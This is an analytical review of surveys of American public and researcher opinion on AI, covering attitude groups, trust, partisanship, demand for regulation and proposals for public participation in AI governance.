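In *Whose AI*, Bao and colleagues applied latent class analysis to the 2020 survey's questions about five possible benefits of AI, such as a stronger economy, and five possible risks, such as lost jobs. They found five groups of respondents, whose sizes Rafe and colleagues report.

| Group | Share | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.3% | Risks outweigh benefits |
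| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High risks and high benefits |
| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate risks and benefits |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low risks and low benefits |

None of the groups expected high benefits and low risks. Enthusiasts surely existed in 2020, but they were too few, or their answers too varied, to form a group of their own. The ambivalent group is the hardest to see in ordinary averages, because its hopes and fears cancel out and make it look neutral.

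Rafe and colleagues reported limited demographic differences between the groups, and Bao and colleagues described attitudes at the time as "not overtly politicized". The groups differed more clearly in their news habits. Bao notes that people who followed political and science news about equally tended to be more ambivalent, while those who followed much more political than science news tended to be more skeptical.

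Bao repeated the analysis with 2,199 AI researchers surveyed in 2022, using eight of the ten effects. Unlike the public, the researchers included an enthusiastic group. They were 41% ambivalent, 23% supportive and 21% skeptical, and the remaining 15% had weaker views. On a seven-point scale of likelihood, they gave "strengthen the U.S. economy" an average of 5.2, against 3.7 for the public in 2020. But they rated AI displacing workers (5.0 against 5.1) and giving some people too much power (5.2 against 5.1) about as likely as the public did. As with trust in science, the difference was in expected benefits rather than expected harms. Only 8% of the researchers Bao contacted took part, so the sizes of the groups are uncertain.

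Skeptical researchers were also more liberal than the other groups of researchers, but among the public in 2020, Democrats were more supportive of AI than Republicans. There doesn't seem to be a fixed liberal or conservative position on AI.

Rafe and colleagues analyzed 5,255 respondents to a random-sample Pew survey of August 2024 and classed 42.8% as "Concerned Pragmatists", 29.1% as "Extreme Alarm", 17.5% as "Moderate Skeptics" and 10.6% as "AI Ambivalent". These figures cannot be compared directly with the five groups of 2020. Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were about a particular risk, and none asked them to rate AI's benefits. The analysis therefore could not identify people who expect both great benefits and great harm, some of whom are probably in the Extreme Alarm group. The two studies also use "ambivalent" differently. In the 2024 data, the AI Ambivalent were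 the least worried of the four groups, and 44% of them were more excited than concerned.

Rafe and colleagues' claim that their groups differ in kind and not just in degree is doubtful, at least for the three largest. The typical Moderate Skeptic was "somewhat concerned" about all six risks, the typical Concerned Pragmatist "very concerned" and the typical member of Extreme Alarm "extremely concerned". This looks a lot like a single scale of worry divided into three. Some of the pattern may just come from people giving the same answer to every question. The method assumes that answers are unrelated within groups, but they were still related in 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. Rafe and colleagues attribute this largely to the shared answer format.

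Politics explained little about which group respondents were in. Republicans had 1.2 times the odds Democrats had of being in Extreme Alarm rather than being Concerned Pragmatists, with a margin of error that extends down to no difference. But more liberal respondents also had slightly higher odds of being in Extreme Alarm. Background traits, including age, gender, race, income and party, together accounted for very little of the variation.

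### Does trust lead to support?

*In AI We Trust*, by Shiyu Yang, Nicole Krause and colleagues, used a national survey of American adults. It found that people with more trust in those responsible for managing AI were more supportive of AI. This link was partly direct and partly explained by how people perceived AI's risks and benefits.

Analyses of this kind usually divide the total link between trust and support into three parts:

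total = *c* + *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

The direct part, *c*, is the link between trust and support that remains among people who see the same risks and benefits. *a*₁ is how much perceived benefit rises with trust, and *b*₁ is how much support rises with perceived benefit, so their product is the part of the link that runs through benefit. The last term is the part that runs through perceived risk. If trusting people see less risk, and people who see less risk are more supportive, *a*₂ and *b*₂ are both negative, so their product is positive and adds to support.

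The link between trust and support differed between liberals and conservatives, as did the link between trust and the news people followed. Yang and colleagues concluded that Americans were beginning to see AI in political terms. If they are right, a campaign that raised trust in those who manage AI might increase support more in one group than in the other.

Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 American adults and compared four explanations for people's opinions of AI. Trust was the strongest predictor, followed by ways of coping with the perceived threat of AI, media use and knowledge. People who trusted AI corporations and science had more positive opinions. The low rank of knowledge is further evidence against the deficit model.

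Neither study can show that trust causes support, because each measured both at a single point in time. Someone who finds a chatbot useful may come to support AI and then come to trust the chatbot's maker. A generally optimistic person may trust institutions and welcome new technology without either attitude causing the other. Either would produce the same correlation as trust causing support. Splitting the correlation into direct and indirect parts doesn't help, because the split assumes that trust comes first. Trust in AI companies and a good opinion of AI are also so similar that it would be surprising if they weren't correlated.

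### An experiment with partisan cues

For *Polarized platforms*, Calice and colleagues ran an experiment inside a national survey on the belief that social media algorithms skew the news. They tested the effect of partisan cues, which signal where a party stands on an issue. They randomly assigned respondents to different cues, so the groups differed only by chance before seeing them. Any difference in their answers that is too large for chance must then come from the cues.

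Cues from people's own party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to perceive bias, while cues from the opposing party affected only Democrats. This may be because many Republicans had already made up their minds, since some politicians had been complaining for some time that platforms were biased against them, but the paper's abstract doesn't settle whether that is the reason.

The survey experiment is the group's best evidence that politicians can shape opinion about an AI system. But it tested a belief that was already political, and cues may not work as well on less political questions, such as whether AI will improve medicine. It also measured answers soon after people saw the cue, so it does not show whether the effect lasts.

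*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI has become very partisan. The study used a random-sample panel from 2023 to 2025 to compare views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on qualities such as credibility, prudence and freedom from bias. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, largely because they doubted one aspect of their prudence, but these views were less tied to politics.

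This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' conclusion, since climate science is so politicized that AI could be less so and still be somewhat partisan. It also suggests a different reading of the 2020 survey's 32-point gap between Democrats and Republicans over university scientists. That question named AI but asked about university scientists in general, so the gap may reflect the parties' views of universities more than their views of AI.

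## Regulation and the public's say in AI

Neither of the group's topline reports appears to include a question on whether the government should regulate AI more. Calice and colleagues came closest in 2020, when they asked how much respondents trusted agencies that oversee AI, such as the Departments of Transportation and Defense, to keep society's best interest in mind. Only 13.6% mostly or very much trusted them. Including those who answered "somewhat", the share was 52.6%, well above the figure for Congress. The group used published polls for evidence on what Americans want regulators to do.

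### Fifteen surveys on regulation

In their 2024 review, *Societal guardrails for AI*, Eom and colleagues drew on fifteen US surveys from the previous four years. They found that Americans were divided over AI's uses but generally wanted more regulation and government oversight before fully embracing the technology. Americans welcomed some uses, such as screening for skin cancer, and most thought it important to address racial bias and inequality before AI comes into wide use.

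A review like this is better evidence for the direction of opinion than for its strength. GovAI cautions in *What does the public think about AI* that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame a question, whom they sample and when. Fifteen surveys over four years are bound to differ in all these ways, so if most of them still show support for more regulation, the wording of one poll can't be the reason. But averaging their percentages would mean little if one pollster asked whether regulation is important and another asked whether the government has done enough.

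The results on bias depend a lot on which question is asked. In the 2020 survey, 39.8% of respondents thought it likely, very likely or certain that AI would worsen inequality, while 65.4% said the same about lost jobs. A majority could still want action on bias, because people can take a problem seriously without being sure it will happen. But someone who saw only the 2020 figure would probably conclude that Americans cared less about bias than the review suggests.

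"More regulation" can also mean different things. A person who wants to ban police use of facial recognition and a person who wants labels on AI-made images might give a pollster the same answer.

### Demand for regulation in 2026

More recent polls support the review's main finding. In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). In June and July, the figure was 68%, not a statistically significant change, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Both surveys used a random-sample panel.

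Quinnipiac University got higher figures in September 2026 with different questions. In its poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

The Annenberg and Quinnipiac results are more similar than they appear. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% wanted more regulation and 22% said the government had done about the right amount. Many in the second group may well think guardrails are important, and the two groups together make up 90% of the sample. Opposition was also about the same size in both polls, with 8% telling Annenberg that the government had done too much and 9% opposing the safety standards Quinnipiac asked about.

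Quinnipiac's question about standards is more informative than the one about guardrails because it included a drawback, slower progress. Few people object to guardrails in the abstract, but a large majority accepted this drawback. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. The poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised these figures. The question about standards also left out other possible drawbacks, such as falling behind China.

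Majorities of both parties want more regulation, but the majority is much larger among Democrats. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. That 22-point gap is more than twice the gap over federal research funding in the group's 2025 survey, where the parties barely differed on risk. Some Republicans may have been reluctant to fault the government while a Republican was president.

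Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive wanted more regulation, compared with 83% of those who expected it to be very negative.

It is less clear who Americans want to regulate AI. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* describes broad support for regulation among people who trust neither companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own. Independent safety standards may be so popular because they seem to avoid relying on either.

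### The case for a public say

Brossard and Scheufele propose a different response to this distrust. In *Experts Alone Can't Handle AI*, a 2023 essay first published on the website The Conversation, they and Newman argued that the public should help decide how society uses AI. They compared AI with research on recombinant DNA, which involves moving genes from one organism to another. Scientists and policymakers met in 1975 at the Asilomar conference in Pacific Grove, California, to decide the future of that research, with very little input from the public. Brossard and her colleagues think a wider group would probably have discussed cost and access as well as science and ethics, and that recent gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease might then have been affordable.

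They saw the same thing happening with AI. Researchers met in Pacific Grove again in 2017 to write principles for AI, and in September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer was about to hold the first of several forums with technology leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The authors argued that such leaders have commercial interests and may overlook consequences that matter to other people, and that even good science will not produce the right options if nobody asks the questions the public cares about. They added that the public wants a say and distrusts Congress and the industry, and that societies have limited time to debate AI in good faith before its problems overwhelm them.

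The claim about sickle cell treatments is doubtful. The treatments came almost fifty years after the conference, and their price depends on patents, manufacturing and insurance, which a discussion in 1975 might not have changed much. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a small group of experts will leave out questions that matter to others.

Survey researchers can evidently miss a subject too, and respondents can't raise one that isn't on the questionnaire. Neither of the group's topline reports mentions data centers, for example, yet opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys in 2026. Views on regulation and on AI's overall impact hardly changed between the two surveys. Protesters rallied in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers.

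The speed of that change is also relevant to the claim that time for a debate is limited. The three authors don't say when it will be too late, which makes the claim hard to test. But many people seem to have made up their minds about data centers only after companies had started building them nearby.

### Principles and responsibility

In the 2025 survey, Eom and colleagues asked respondents to pick from a list the five most important principles for guiding AI research and development. Respondents favored safety, transparency and accountability, among others.

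AI researchers already discuss all three of these principles, and respondents chose from a list that researchers wrote, so the result can't show that experts have missed anything. People's choices from such a list can still show different priorities. Bao cites a 2022 study in which the American public put safety, performance and privacy first, while people who work with AI put fairness first.

About two-thirds of respondents to the 2025 survey agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. "Strongly agree" was the most common answer, at 24.8%, while no more than 7.4% strongly agreed with any of the other seven statements about these systems. In the same survey, 41.5% thought generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, which also suggests that many had its makers or users in mind when they answered the question about responsibility.

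### What AI researchers expected

Scheufele, Brossard and Newman also pointed out that AI experts themselves are uneasy, citing the group's 2022 survey of almost 2,200 AI researchers, the one Bao used to identify opinion groups. The table compares the researchers' answers with the public's in 2020. The last column leaves out people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

| | Researchers, 2022 | Public, 2020 | Public with an opinion, 2020 |
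|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have unintended consequences | 90.3% | 69.0% | 91% |
| Society is not prepared for AI's effects | 75.9% | 52.4% | 72% |

The researchers' greater readiness to give an opinion could explain most of why they appear much more worried than the public. About a quarter of the public took no position on each statement, and the rest answered much as the researchers did. Excluding undecided researchers too would raise the researchers' figures somewhat, so a gap may remain.

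The survey went to researchers who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. Because only 8% responded, Bao checked for bias by comparing people who answered the first email with those who answered only after reminders, and found no significant differences in age, gender or attention to political and science news. This is somewhat reassuring, but people who answer a third reminder may still differ from those who never answer. The survey ran in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT, so the researchers' views may have changed a good deal since.

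Researchers who expect AI to have unintended consequences do not necessarily want public participation, and might prefer more safety testing or stricter professional rules. Bao asked researchers directly who should have a say in developing AI regulation. Those who read social science research on AI were more inclined to include citizens, users and civic groups, as were those who rejected the idea that the social sciences rank below the "hard" sciences. Reading such research may broaden people's views, or people with broad views may be more likely to read it.

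### How much of a say people want

The three authors relied on the 2020 survey for evidence of the public's wish to take part. In it, 64.6% of respondents agreed that the public should have a say in how society uses science and technology, and only 27.8% agreed that scientists should be able to do their research without consulting the public. Both statements were about science in general, although they came at the end of a long questionnaire on AI.

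Fewer than half of respondents (45.8%) disagreed with the statement and wanted scientists to consult the public, while 27.8% agreed with it and 26.5% took no side. They were also divided on whether scientists should follow their own judgment even when the public still needs persuading, with 31.8% agreeing and 35.9% disagreeing. People seem to care more about how society uses research than about how scientists carry it out.

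The authors wrote that the desire for participation "goes hand in hand" with distrust of government and industry. Since 65.4% of respondents distrusted Congress on AI, at least 30% must have both distrusted it and wanted a public say. But the published results don't show whether distrustful people were more likely than others to want a say.

In 2025, Mackey and colleagues asked 7,066 respondents more detailed questions about what science events, such as the Wisconsin Science Festival, should be designed to do. The table shows the share who agreed with each goal.

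| Science events should... | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| let me express ethical and societal concerns | 77.7% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| give the public a say about stopping work that crosses moral boundaries | 51.3% | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| let me try to change scientists' minds about the ethics of their research | 47.7% | 43.9% | 52.4% |
| let people like me tell scientists that some research is off-limits | 38.4% | 32.2% | 46.7% |
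| let me try to change scientists' minds about how they do research | 35.4% | 31.8% | 39.9% |

Most people wanted to voice concerns, but far fewer wanted to tell scientists what to study or how. Republicans and Democrats agreed about voicing concerns, but Republicans were much more likely to want a say in stopping research. Giving the public a veto could therefore be a partisan issue. Some respondents may have thought a festival was the wrong place to make decisions about research. Others may have doubted that their input would matter, since only 40.8% thought scientists value hearing public views that might change their minds on ethical questions.

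When Mackey and colleagues made respondents choose between two statements, 49% said public opinion should play an important role in guiding policy on scientific issues, and 51% said it should not because the issues are too complex for the average person. Pew's 2024 figures were almost identical, at 48% and 51%, so the opt-in panel probably doesn't explain the near-even split. Support for a public say may have been higher in 2020 because respondents could agree with that survey's statement without rejecting another. Someone might also object to making policy by opinion poll but welcome a forum where citizens hear the evidence first.

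The worry about complexity is reasonable, since only 9.7% of respondents in 2020 felt mostly or very informed about the regulatory and legal questions AI raises. Scheufele, Brossard and Newman can reply that technical experts have no special authority on values. That is a good answer to whether an algorithm should ever decide who gets a hospital bed. It is less convincing for skin cancer screening, where people would need to know how many cancers the AI misses compared with a doctor before they could apply their values. The three researchers partly accept this, since they want the best available science to inform public debate.

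In 2025, Eom and colleagues asked what percentage of future debate about AI policy should focus on science and what percentage on the public's values. Respondents gave 57% to science and 42% to values. The public seems to want more science in the debate than the three authors' argument might suggest, since they had called technical input from industry "only a small piece of the regulatory puzzle". But 42% is still a large share, and respondents may have understood "science" to include research on AI's effects on society. The figures are presumably averages, so respondents could also have been split between those who wanted mostly science and those who wanted mostly values.

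### Forms of participation

Polls can show that people want a say in AI, but they can't determine which form of participation would work. *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) points out that polls alone don't help citizens engage with a new technology or with one another. It recommends combining methods, including public forums.

California's Office of Data and Innovation hosts Engaged California, a platform that uses AI to help people deliberate about AI's impact on work and society. In Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes adding local and national citizens' assemblies, which usually bring together randomly selected citizens to study an issue and make recommendations.

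The form of public participation will affect who takes part. Bao reports that most of the opinion groups in the 2020 survey strongly supported a public say in science and technology. The exceptions were the indifferent and ambiguous groups, about 14% of the sample, which included more members of minorities whom AI disproportionately affects. A platform that relies on volunteers would probably miss many people in these groups. A randomly selected assembly has a better chance of reaching them, but its organizers would still have to persuade people with little interest in having a say to take part.
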